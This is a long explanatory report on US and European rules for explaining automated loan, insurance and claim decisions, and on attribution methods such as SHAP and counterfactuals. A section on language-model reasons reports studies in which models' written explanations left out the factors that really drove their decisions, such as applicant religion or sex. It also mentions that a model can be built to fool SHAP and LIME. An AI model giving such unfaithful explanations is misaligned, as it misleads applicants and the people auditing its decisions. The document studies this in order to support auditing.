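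The same problem affects the tests that researchers use to judge whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the model's behaviour. One test removes the cited factors and checks whether the score changes, while another keeps only those factors and checks whether the score stays the same. When either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, an explanation that cites only one of them fails the first test and passes the second. Shanklin and colleagues compare three accepted tests, including these two, and show that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. A vendor's claim that its reasons are "faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor names the test.

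### What would have changed the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. An attribution instead assigns each input a share of the score gap that led to the refusal.

The applicant with 85 points needed 45 more to reach the cut-off of 130. Matching the near-cut-off average on utilisation would have raised her score to 110, and matching it on credit age as well would have raised it to 130. Both factors are true reasons, but neither would have been enough alone at those levels.

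There are usually many counterfactuals for one refusal. Nair and colleagues suggest looking for the nearest point at which the model would approve, and possibly restricting the search to things the applicant can change, such as her card balance but not the age of her oldest account. They caution that the lender only estimates where the approval line lies, and that a different reference point for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

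A counterfactual can't replace the statement of reasons. Suppose another applicant scores 128 on the same scorecard and is 25 points below the near-cut-off average on utilisation. One fewer recent inquiry might have got him the loan, which would be useful to know, but a letter that mentioned only inquiries would leave out utilisation, the main reason for his low score.

The reverse problem, a true reason that doesn't help, is common where several rules can each block a request. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for US public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and a home suitable to live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. A small language model explained the refusal by citing only the assets. That reason was correct, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would have been refused again because of the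 home.

Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules from software access control and US benefits. In six of the seven, when two or more reasons for refusal applied, citing one was almost never enough to show the person how to reverse the decision. In 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, no change to the cited facts would have reversed the decision. Checking whether the cited reasons were correct detected these failures no better than chance. The strongest current models cited enough facts in 92% to 99% of the refusals with several reasons. The study gave the models the full rules, so these results measure how well they explain a known policy, not whether they can explain their own judgement.

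### How often methods and models disagree

LIME, another common attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's record, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Nair and colleagues consider it unsuitable for explaining refusals when the applicant is far from the approval cutoff, because a formula fitted to records similar to the applicant's may not hold for records near the cutoff.

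In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) compared LIME with SHAP on a model trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods agreed on eight of the ten most important factors but ranked them differently. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, and a correlation this size could be due to chance. Some of the difference may come from the samples, since they ran SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50. The order still matters for a notice with four reasons because it determines which four appear.

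Retraining can also change the reasons. Researchers have repeatedly found that equally accurate models give conflicting attributions, according to the review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). On Taiwanese credit card data, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that the strongest and weakest factors kept similar ranks across models, while those in the middle shifted a lot. If the same holds for individual applicants, the first reason on a notice will usually be more dependable than the last.

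Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared how much explanations disagreed after retraining a model and after drawing a new sample of people for the comparison. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, such as a German credit file with 988 records. The new sample generally caused more on large ones, such as a US-style credit dataset with 45,000. Both effects remained for applicants for whom the model's predictions were confident. They also stress that the comparison population is part of what SHAP measures. Two lenders that choose different populations won't reach the same answer by using more computing power.

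A lender has to describe the model it used, so its notice isn't false just because another model would have produced a different one. The existence of equally good models matters more for whether the lender can justify its decision. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) relates this multiplicity to what Black, Raghavan and Barocas called a "crisis of justifiability", which arises when one model refuses a loan that another, equally accurate one would approve. The lender can describe its model's reasons accurately and still have no good answer to why it chose that model.

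### Whether readable models remove the problem

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and others making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly. Pratama and Tseng trace her argument to known weaknesses of SHAP and LIME, including that someone can build a model to fool both. A points scorecard is readable, as is an additive model that replaces the points with a curve for each factor.

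With such a model, the lender can read each factor's effect without estimating it. Staff can also spot an odd effect, such as a long credit history counting against people, before the model goes into use. But the leading reason can still depend on the comparison group, as it did with the fully readable scorecard in this section's first example. If the lender adds interactions, even a short formula needs a rule for dividing joint effects, as Nair and colleagues show. A readable model doesn't guarantee an accurate letter either. Earnest's refinancing model was a scorecard, and the alleged fault lay in its menu of reasons.

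The case for readable models is therefore strong, although they do not remove the problem. They leave no doubt about what the model does with each input. An exact Shapley calculation on a few groups of factors removes some of that doubt for a complex model, but it covers only one applicant at a time and gives no overview of the model.

How much accuracy a lender loses by using a readable model depends on its data. Pratama and Tseng report that ensembles of decision trees usually beat simple regression on credit data by a noticeable but not overwhelming margin. Their model combined five others, and at the chosen cut-off it caught only six more defaults out of 1,422 than a tuned random forest, a standard tree-based method. The random forest isn't readable either, so this comparison shows only that combining the five models helped very little.

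### Reasons written by language models

A lender might use a language model only to turn an attribution into a readable letter. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a small model of 2.7 billion parameters, giving it the top four factors, each marked as raising or lowering the risk, and telling it not to use numbers. In a case they audited, the model wrote that three of the four factors raised the applicant's risk when the attribution showed that they lowered it. One case from a small model doesn't give an error rate, but the prompt's instructions didn't prevent the mistake. A lender can avoid this error by using a fixed phrase for each factor that leaves out the direction of its effect.

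The problem is harder when the language model both makes the decision and writes the reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) repeats an argument that such reasons are open to doubt because the model produces them in the same way as its prediction, with no separate information about how it reached that prediction.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on financial data, including a set of 79,206 loans. The study asked each model whether a factor would raise, lower or not affect its prediction, and compared the answer with the model's SHAP values. On the loan data, when the models also had to explain their answers, they gave the same direction as the SHAP values for between 3 and 8 of the 12 numerical factors, where guessing would get 4. The questions were about each factor in general, so the test didn't cover explanations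 of individual refusals. The models were also poor at predicting repayment.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Each application had two versions that differed in one characteristic, and the paper looked for characteristics that changed the approval rate but that the models rarely mentioned in their written reasoning. Five of the seven models approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and usually did not give sex as a reason. Two models favoured applications written in a formal tone.

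In Claude Sonnet 4, stating that the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised approvals by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as decisive in one version and outweighed by other strengths in the other. These average effects are small, and all seven models date from 2025. But for an applicant whose result changed, religion made the difference, and a notice based on the written reasoning would have cited her debts instead. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of sex or religion.

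There is also evidence that these explanations are informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict the first model's answer to a similar case. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the explanations helped for every model, correcting between 11% and 37% of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the similar case wrong.

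Explanations that are informative on average can still fall short of the lender's duty to each applicant. Training may narrow this gap. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), models that had learned from examples could identify the factors behind their decisions but struggled to state them when asked to explain those decisions. Rewarding the models for naming influential factors and omitting the others raised the correlation between the stated factors and the influential ones to as much as 0.664.

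### What would support a claim of accuracy

A lender with an additive scorecard is safest, because the commentary describes two methods it can follow. For a model with interactions, a Shapley attribution on grouped factors is the most defensible, provided that the reference applicants are near the cut-off and the lender set the rule for selecting them in advance. A lender that uses SHAP with all applicants as the comparison population can cite the commentary's other method, if it fills in missing values without using correlations. LIME is harder to defend for applicants far from the cut-off. A counterfactual can supplement the reasons. A lender needs outside evidence before it can rely on a language model's own account.

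Several checks would give a court or examiner something to assess:

- Confirm that every input with an effect on the score has its own accurate phrase, and that the software or staff can select it. This would have caught the gaps in Earnest's menu.
- Check that the attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. This catches errors in the calculation but doesn't show that the reference was a sensible choice.
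- Run the method on an additive scorecard and compare its reasons with those from the commentary's methods. This tests directly whether the results are substantially similar.
- Replace the cited factors with the reference's values, first one at a time and then together. If the score barely moves when all of them change, the notice has probably left out a principal reason.
- Repeat the calculation with another defensible comparison group. Where the leading reasons differ and the notice has room, the lender can cite both.
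- Build simulated data with a known risk formula, as Sudjianto and Burakov did, and count how often the fitted model gives the same leading reason as the true one.

The same approach works when a language model makes the decision, because the lender can change the inputs and see how the output changes without relying on the model's written explanation. AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 model calls per applicant to estimate SHAP values on the loan data, which is practical for an audit sample and perhaps for every refusal. The paired applications that Arcuschin and colleagues used can show whether a forbidden characteristic affects decisions, but only if a person or another model tests for that characteristic.

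## The European right to an explanation of an automated decision

When a European lender refuses an applicant, she normally has to ask for an explanation, and the lender does not generally owe her a list of principal reasons. Her main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR covers almost any company that handles personal data, so its rules on automated decisions apply to insurers and phone companies as well as banks.

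### How Articles 22 and 15 fit together

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, reads this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

The ban has three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if the person consents or if automation is necessary for a contract with her, as a note in the National Law Review explains. It may also do so if EU or national law authorises the decision. A company that relies on consent or a contract must let the person have a human intervene, express her view and contest the decision. Under Article 22, a company may use health data in these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public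 interest.

The right to an explanation comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to their own data. Under paragraph 1(h), people can ask whether a company makes automated decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The company has a month to answer, or up to three for complex requests.

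Article 15 guarantees this information "at least" for the decisions that Article 22 covers. A company that can show a human made the decision can therefore argue that it doesn't have to explain the logic, though it must still give the person a copy of their data. Much of the litigation is about whether Article 22 covers a decision.

If the borrower from the first section lived in Vienna, the right would cover her refusal, because nobody read her file. It probably wouldn't cover the homeowner's refusal, because an investigator visited the house and reached his own conclusion. The patient's case depends on what the physician did. If he signed whatever the software recommended, a regulator could treat the denial as automated despite his signature.

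Legal scholars disputed for years whether Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of an individual decision or only to a general description of the system. The GDPR uses the phrase "explanation of the decision" only in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but are not binding. The Court largely settled the dispute in 2025. It had earlier ruled on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

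### When a credit score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, collects data on consumers and sells lenders a score that predicts whether each person will repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to provide information about the logic behind the score and to erase some data, as Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

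The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no further action. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the CJEU. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when making, performing or ending a contract with the person.

The Court of Justice first read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of someone's future ability to pay, as the law firm Noerr explains. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect on the applicant was also significant because, according to the German court's account of the facts, a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal.

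Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* also quotes the judges on a gap that SCHUFA's reading would leave. If only the lender's act counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its scores. The lender would have to, but usually couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates them.

The Court didn't say how much a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below some level. Its underwriters may be following the score, or they may be reaching the same view independently from the same missed payments. The refusal rate is the same either way, but the bank draws strongly on the score only in the first case. To show that its underwriters judged independently, a bank would need files in which they recorded their own reasons, preferably including some in which they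 departed from the score.

If a score counts as a decision, the agency also needs one of the exceptions to the ban. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one. The CJEU had expressed serious doubts about the German provision.

### The phone contract at ten euros a month

In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known as CK because she had failed an automated credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her score was good, as the consumer law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out.

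CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check. The company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court ruled against it, and the decision became final. According to the CJEU's press release, the Austrian court found that the company had given CK no meaningful information about the logic, or at least had not sufficiently explained why it could not do so.

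CK then asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to enforce that decision. The city declined because it thought the company had already done enough, so CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court. The court noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed didn't fit the refusal, because it described a customer with good credit, while the operator had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. So either the disclosed profile wasn't the one behind the refusal, or the explanation left out whatever had counted against her, or both.

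The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose and whether CK was entitled to enough information to check its accuracy. On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile (quoted by the German blog datenschutz notizen). The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand.

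The words "actually applied" matter most for CK. It would not be enough for the company to describe accurately how it usually scores people if it had handled her file differently, or to give her a profile it produced afterwards to answer her request. Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour had gone further in his non-binding opinion to the Court. He wanted the information to be complete enough for the person to verify a consistent, causal link between the method and the result. CK could have used that test immediately, since a good score does not lead to a refusal without some further step.

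The duty to explain falls on the company that ran the assessment, so Dun & Bradstreet, the credit agency, had to explain it even though CK had dealt with the phone operator.

Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority sent a circular to the trade association for financial service providers about what it called the special right to information in credit scoring (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The authority used the judgment to make companies aware of their duties, and the circular was not an enforcement action.

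### What a sufficient explanation contains

The CJEU requires a company to explain an automated decision so that the person affected can understand which of her data the company used and how. The company cannot do this by providing only a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step in the process, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The company must explain even a complex model.

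The right is therefore to an explanation rather than to disclosure of the algorithm, as Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises it. A formula is insufficient because most people can't use it to find out what happened to them, and even an expert would also need the values that the company had entered.

The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, a national court might accept the company telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This counterfactual explanation wouldn't satisfy US law on its own.

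For the borrower with 615 points, a European answer might read:

> Our software used three facts from your credit report. You had no missed payments, which earned you 60 points. Your credit history of three years earned 35, and ten years would have earned 90. Your card balances, at 85% of your limits, earned 20, and balances below 30% would have earned 80. With the 500 points that every applicant receives, your total was 615. We refuse applications below 640. With card balances below 30% of your limits, you would have scored 675 and passed.

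This explanation covers the data, how the lender used them, the result and a change that would have reversed it. It is longer than the US letter, and she also learns from it that her payment record helped.

An explanation of this kind is easy to produce from a scorecard. For a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, the lender would have to choose which changes to report, and the judgment gives no rule for choosing them. Since a counterfactual can miss the main reason for a low score, the lender should also say which data affected the score most. That again requires a comparison group, and the phrase "the procedure and principles actually applied" doesn't specify which applicants the lender should compare her with.

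To give this counterfactual, the company must also keep her original data and a working copy of the system it used that day. It needs both to show that lower balances, with nothing else changed, would have produced 675 points. If it has since replaced the model, a rerun on the new one would not explain the original decision.

### How a court weighs trade secrets

Credit agencies have a commercial reason to hide their weights, because competitors could copy the model and applicants could game it. Under the GDPR's recitals, the right of access shouldn't harm trade secrets, but protecting them shouldn't lead to a refusal to provide any information.

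Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data. This issue arose in CK's case because one way to check her score would have been to compare it with scores the company gave other people.

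As a general rule, Austrian law denied access if it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because it settles in advance a question that an authority or court must weigh case by case.

Companies can't decide for themselves that secrecy outweighs the applicant's right to an explanation. They have to be able to produce the information before they can ask an authority or court to protect it, so a company that doesn't know why its model refused someone has nothing to submit. The judgment gives less guidance on how to weigh the two interests. A plain account of the main factors and their effect on one applicant would rarely let a competitor rebuild the model, so an authority should have little trouble ordering one. Whether a company must disclose the exact weight of every input is harder to decide, and national courts may well disagree.

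### The AI Act's right, and why nobody can use it yet

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. It applies when a company or public body bases a decision on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*.

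Article 86 is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" an AI system's output, even if they aren't solely automated. If a bank's underwriter reads an AI score and then makes a real decision of her own, the bank would still have to explain it. The duty falls on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. CK would therefore ask the phone operator for an explanation, not the credit agency, even though the agency might know far more.

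Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. The list includes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except systems for detecting financial fraud. In insurance, it covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It separately lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, including healthcare.

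The homeowner would therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because the model that flagged his claim was used to detect fraud and his policy covered a house. Article 86 would probably not cover a private health insurer's software for refusing a particular scan either, since approving treatment is neither pricing nor risk assessment in the usual sense. The entry on benefits might require a public health service to explain a similar refusal.

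The Act also applies only to AI systems, and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules people wrote. A lender whose staff chose every point on a scorecard by hand could argue that it has no AI system. That argument wouldn't help under the GDPR, which applies to automated decisions regardless of the technology. The European Commission published guidelines on what counts as an AI system in February 2025 and draft guidelines on high-risk uses in May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The final high-risk guidelines are due by August 2027.

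Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The rules that make a system high-risk were due to apply from the same day, but a few days earlier the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Those uses include credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

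The amending regulation did not change Article 86, but people could not yet use it. In December 2025, when the delay was still a proposal, the Commission pointed out that no AI system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 would have no practical effect even if it were in force. The Commission made this point in slides that the Council of the EU circulated as *Omnibus VII* (2025).

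If a system was on the market or in service before December 2027, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that keeps using an unchanged model from 2026 could therefore argue in 2029 that it owes no explanation under Article 86. The argument is a serious one because "operators" includes those that use AI systems, although the regulation's recital on this grace period is mostly about the companies that supply them. Public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

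Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. Someone who can get an explanation under the GDPR must therefore request it under the GDPR. Article 86 mainly covers the remaining decisions, in which a human takes a real part, such as an underwriter's refusal of a life insurance policy after reading an AI risk score.

### New rights for consumer borrowers

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives borrowers a more immediate remedy. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. EU countries had to write it into national law by 20 November 2025 and must apply those laws from 20 November 2026.

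When a lender's assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. These rights apply whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, not only when it relies "solely" on it, so a lender can't avoid the duty by showing that an underwriter took part.

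If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell her without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her so, along with her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. She has to ask for an explanation of why the automated processing counted against her.

A directive binds governments, so borrowers rely on the national laws that implement it. A borrower in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private lender, and has to rely on the GDPR until the country implements it. The directive wouldn't have helped CK, because it doesn't treat a contract for a continuing service as credit when the customer pays in instalments as she receives the service, as in most phone contracts.

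### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed broad changes to EU data law in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The proposal would rewrite Article 22, now a right not to face automated decisions, as a list of conditions under which they are allowed. It would also clarify that a company can treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This would remove an obvious objection to automated lending, that banks can lend without automation.

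The first compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the proposed change to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament also has a position, which the German news site netzpolitik.org expects in February 2027, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until a new law takes effect, the current Article 22 and both judgments stand.

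### The United Kingdom's separate course

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. A company may now make significant automated decisions on most of the legal grounds available for other processing, including its own legitimate interests. The older, stricter approach still applies to sensitive data such as health records.

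In return, the company must give people information about the decisions it has taken, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The statute requires companies to consider how far profiling produced the decision, which makes it harder to rely on a reviewer who only confirms the score.

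A British lender therefore needs less justification for using software to refuse loans, but it still has to explain the refusals, and applicants can still ask about the logic. UK courts may take account of the two CJEU judgments but don't have to follow them, because both came after the end of 2020. A British credit agency could still try the argument that the CJEU rejected in SCHUFA's case.

### How the European rights compare with the US notice

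| Source | Who explains | What starts the duty | What the person receives | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever made the automated decision, including a score agency | A request | The procedure and principles applied to her data | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The lender | A request, if the assessment involved automated processing | An explanation and, if she asks, a human review | National laws due to apply since 20 November |
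| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | A request | The AI system's role and the decision's main elements | No practical effect before December 2027 |
| US credit law | The lender | The refusal | The specific principal reasons, or notice that she may ask for them | In force |

The US duty reaches more people because it applies even if they don't suspect that anything went wrong. It also applies whether software or a person refused the loan, so nobody has to litigate what "solely automated" means. But the notice may not show how a factor counted. The European explanation has to show how the company used the applicant's data, which is more useful to someone who wants to dispute the result.

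If US credit law had applied to CK's contract, the operator would have had to tell her within 30 days which factor led to the refusal, or at least that she could ask. The notice might have immediately exposed the conflict with her good score, but it wouldn't have shown her how the credit agency reached its result. In Austria, she had to ask the agency, complain to a regulator and go through two sets of court proceedings before learning what she was entitled to know.

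Neither approach requires the company to prove that its model predicts well. However, a company covered by Article 22 needs a legal ground for leaving the decision to software, which US credit law doesn't require. It also depends more on old records to meet its duty to explain. A US lender that sends its reasons with the refusal can work them out while the model is still in use, but a European applicant may ask for an explanation a year later. The company then has to explain the procedure it actually applied to her, even if it has retrained the model several times since.

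## What US insurers must explain about policies, prices and claims

The states regulate most of the US insurance industry, which has no equivalent of Regulation B, the rule that sets out one set of duties for every refusal of credit. What a customer can find out depends on whether the insurer refused or cancelled her policy, charged her more for it, or declined to pay her claim.

| Decision | Who can get an explanation | What it must contain | Who enforces the duty |
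|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or cancelling a policy | The applicant or policyholder | The source of any consumer report; in many states, specific reasons | Federal agencies for the report notice, state insurance commissioners for the reasons |
| Charging a higher price | A customer who pays more because of a consumer report, and some others under state law | The source of the report; in many states, up to four reasons if credit information raised the price | The same authorities |
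| Denying or reducing a claim | The person claiming | The policy terms and facts behind the decision | State insurance commissioners |

### Refusing or cancelling a policy

Suppose an insurer turns down a woman's application for home insurance after buying a claims history from a company that compiles them. The FCRA treats that history as a consumer report, so the insurer, like a lender, must tell her about the report and name the company that supplied it. It must also tell her that this company didn't make the decision and can't explain it, that she has 60 days to request a free copy, and that she may dispute any errors. But it doesn't have to tell her which past claim counted against her.

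State law often goes further. In 1980 the NAIC wrote the Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Model Act, and more than a dozen states, including California, have enacted versions of it. When an insurer refuses an applicant, it must either give her specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Under the model act, she has 90 business days to ask, and the insurer has 21 business days to answer.

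The answer must also include the information that supports the reasons and name the institutions that supplied it, with exceptions for some material about suspected fraud. A lender can write "length of credit history" without giving the figure it used, but an insurer in these states has to disclose the past claims themselves, so the applicant can see if one of them belongs to the previous owner of the house. If the insurer doesn't answer, the model act lets the applicant ask a court to order it to.

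An insurer can refuse a new applicant for any true reason the law doesn't forbid, but once a car or home policy has run for about two months, most states let the insurer cancel it only on listed grounds, such as unpaid premiums or fraud. A worse score from an updated model is not normally one of those grounds, so an insurer that cancelled because of one could explain the decision accurately and still be unable to justify it.

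### When a higher price requires a notice

The FCRA also treats an increase in the charge for insurance as adverse action. In *Safeco Insurance Company of America v. Burr* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how this applies to new customers. Safeco and GEICO had used credit information to price car policies and had offered the plaintiffs rates above their best ones without sending them a notice.

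Safeco argued that it couldn't have "increased" a price it had never charged before. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a first price counts as an increase if it is higher than the applicant would have paid had the insurer ignored his credit report. The lower court had instead compared the price with the best rate the insurer offered anyone. The Supreme Court reasoned that under that test, insurers would send notices to almost everyone and people would stop paying attention to them.

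A driver might be quoted $1,200 a year when someone with excellent credit would pay $900. If the insurer would have charged him $1,050 without looking at his credit, the report cost him $150 and the insurer must send him a notice. If it would have charged him $1,200 anyway, it doesn't have to, even though better credit would have saved him $300. The GEICO customer was not owed a notice because GEICO would have made him the same offer if his credit score had been neutral.

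An insurer therefore has to work out what it would have charged if credit had been treated as neutral. This is easy if its formula multiplies the premium by a credit factor, since it can set the factor to a neutral value and run the formula again. A model in which credit interacts with age or mileage has no obvious neutral value, and choosing one raises the same difficulty as choosing a comparison group for a refused borrower. The Court didn't have to address such a model. An insurer that stores only the price it charged may be unable to show later that it owed no notice.

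The Court added that after the first policy, the comparison is with the customer's previous price. The insurer doesn't have to repeat the notice at every renewal just because the customer's credit still costs him money.

GEICO won because it owed no notice, and Safeco because its reading of an unsettled statute, though wrong, was not reckless. A policyholder would struggle to bring either case today, since most courts read a 2003 amendment to the FCRA as ending private suits over these notices. Enforcement is therefore left to public authorities, chiefly the Federal Trade Commission.

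Many states also require insurers to give reasons when credit information leads to a higher price or a refusal. These states follow a 2002 model act from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers. Under the act, insurers must give up to four reasons, specific enough for the customer to identify the basis of the decision. "Poor credit rating" is too general. However, insurers may use the standard phrases that credit bureaus supply, a safe harbour that lenders lack.

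Insurers often don't have to explain an individual's price when it rises for other reasons. For car and home insurance, the 1980 model act entitles applicants to reasons for a higher price only if the insurer relied on information that differs from what they provided. For example, a driver can get the reasons if he declares one accident and the insurer charges more after finding two, but not if he pays more because of the address he truthfully gave. Life insurance applicants can get reasons under the act for any offer above standard rates.

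Insurers have to justify their prices to regulators. NAIC (2023) reminded insurers in its model bulletin on AI that property and casualty rates, including those for car and home insurance, must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, whatever method produced them. A regulator can examine the whole rating formula under that standard, but a customer may never learn how it determined her price.

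### Denying or reducing a claim

Nearly every state has a version of NAIC's Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act. Under the common wording, an insurer that denies a claim or offers a compromise must promptly give a reasonable explanation of the basis in the policy for doing so, in relation to the facts or the law. NAIC's companion model regulation also requires an insurer that denies a claim under a specific exclusion to cite that exclusion in the denial.

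The homeowner with the burst pipe might get this letter:

> We are denying your claim for $8,400 of water damage. Your policy covers sudden leaks, but exclusion 4(b) removes coverage for leaks that continue for weeks or months. When our investigator opened the wall, he found rotted timber and thick mineral deposits around the joint, which take months to form.

The denial letter must give both the policy term, exclusion 4(b), and the facts it was applied to, in this case the rot. Some states require more. In California, the insurer must list every basis for the denial and tell the homeowner that he can take the matter to the state insurance department.

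The letter doesn't mention the fraud score of 0.74 that led to the investigator's visit to the house, and the explanation rule doesn't require it to. California's regulation even allows an insurer to withhold information that could alert a claimant to a fraud investigation. Under credit law, by contrast, when a borderline score leads to an underwriter's refusal, the lender must draw its reasons from both the scoring and the underwriter's review.

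Under the same rule, the insurer can't deny the claim on the score alone, because no ordinary policy excludes losses with a score above 0.30. It needs a policy clause and facts showing that the clause applies to the loss. A separate provision of the model act forbids refusing claims without a reasonable investigation, so it would also prohibit using software to deny high-scoring claims automatically.

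When software reduces a claim payment, the insurer has to explain the arithmetic. For example, if a valuation program prices a wrecked car at $11,000 and subtracts $900 for its condition, NAIC's model regulation requires the insurer to itemise the deduction in dollars and be able to support it. Stating that "our system calculated $10,100" meets neither requirement.

Under the model act, the commissioner can act against an insurer that breaks these rules flagrantly and in conscious disregard of them, or often enough to show a general business practice. An insurer may therefore avoid action over one vague letter from one adjuster, but a vague template that software sends to 5,000 people is much easier to treat as a practice. Policyholders usually can't sue under the act, but they can sue for money owed under the policy and, in many states, for bad faith. Different rules apply when a health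 plan refuses a treatment, and state claim-file rules govern which documents the insurer must keep.

### What the model bulletin expects insurers to have

Because a commissioner can't judge an AI model from the letters it leads to, NAIC's members adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 that each state could issue under its own insurance laws. Under the bulletin, an insurer must ensure that its decisions are not "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", whatever tools it uses. The insurer should also have a written programme for managing AI that makes or supports regulated decisions, run by senior managers who answer to the board.

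The controls should be stricter where the possible harm to consumers is greater, where people have less part in the final decision, or where the outcome is harder to explain. They cover a system from its design to its retirement, in pricing, claims and fraud detection alike. Among other things, NAIC expects insurers to address:

- an inventory of predictive models, with detailed documentation of how staff developed and use them
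- testing after launch, for example by comparing a model's results on new cases with its earlier results or with expert review
- checks for model drift, the decline in a model's performance as the population or the data change
- the source, history and quality of the data
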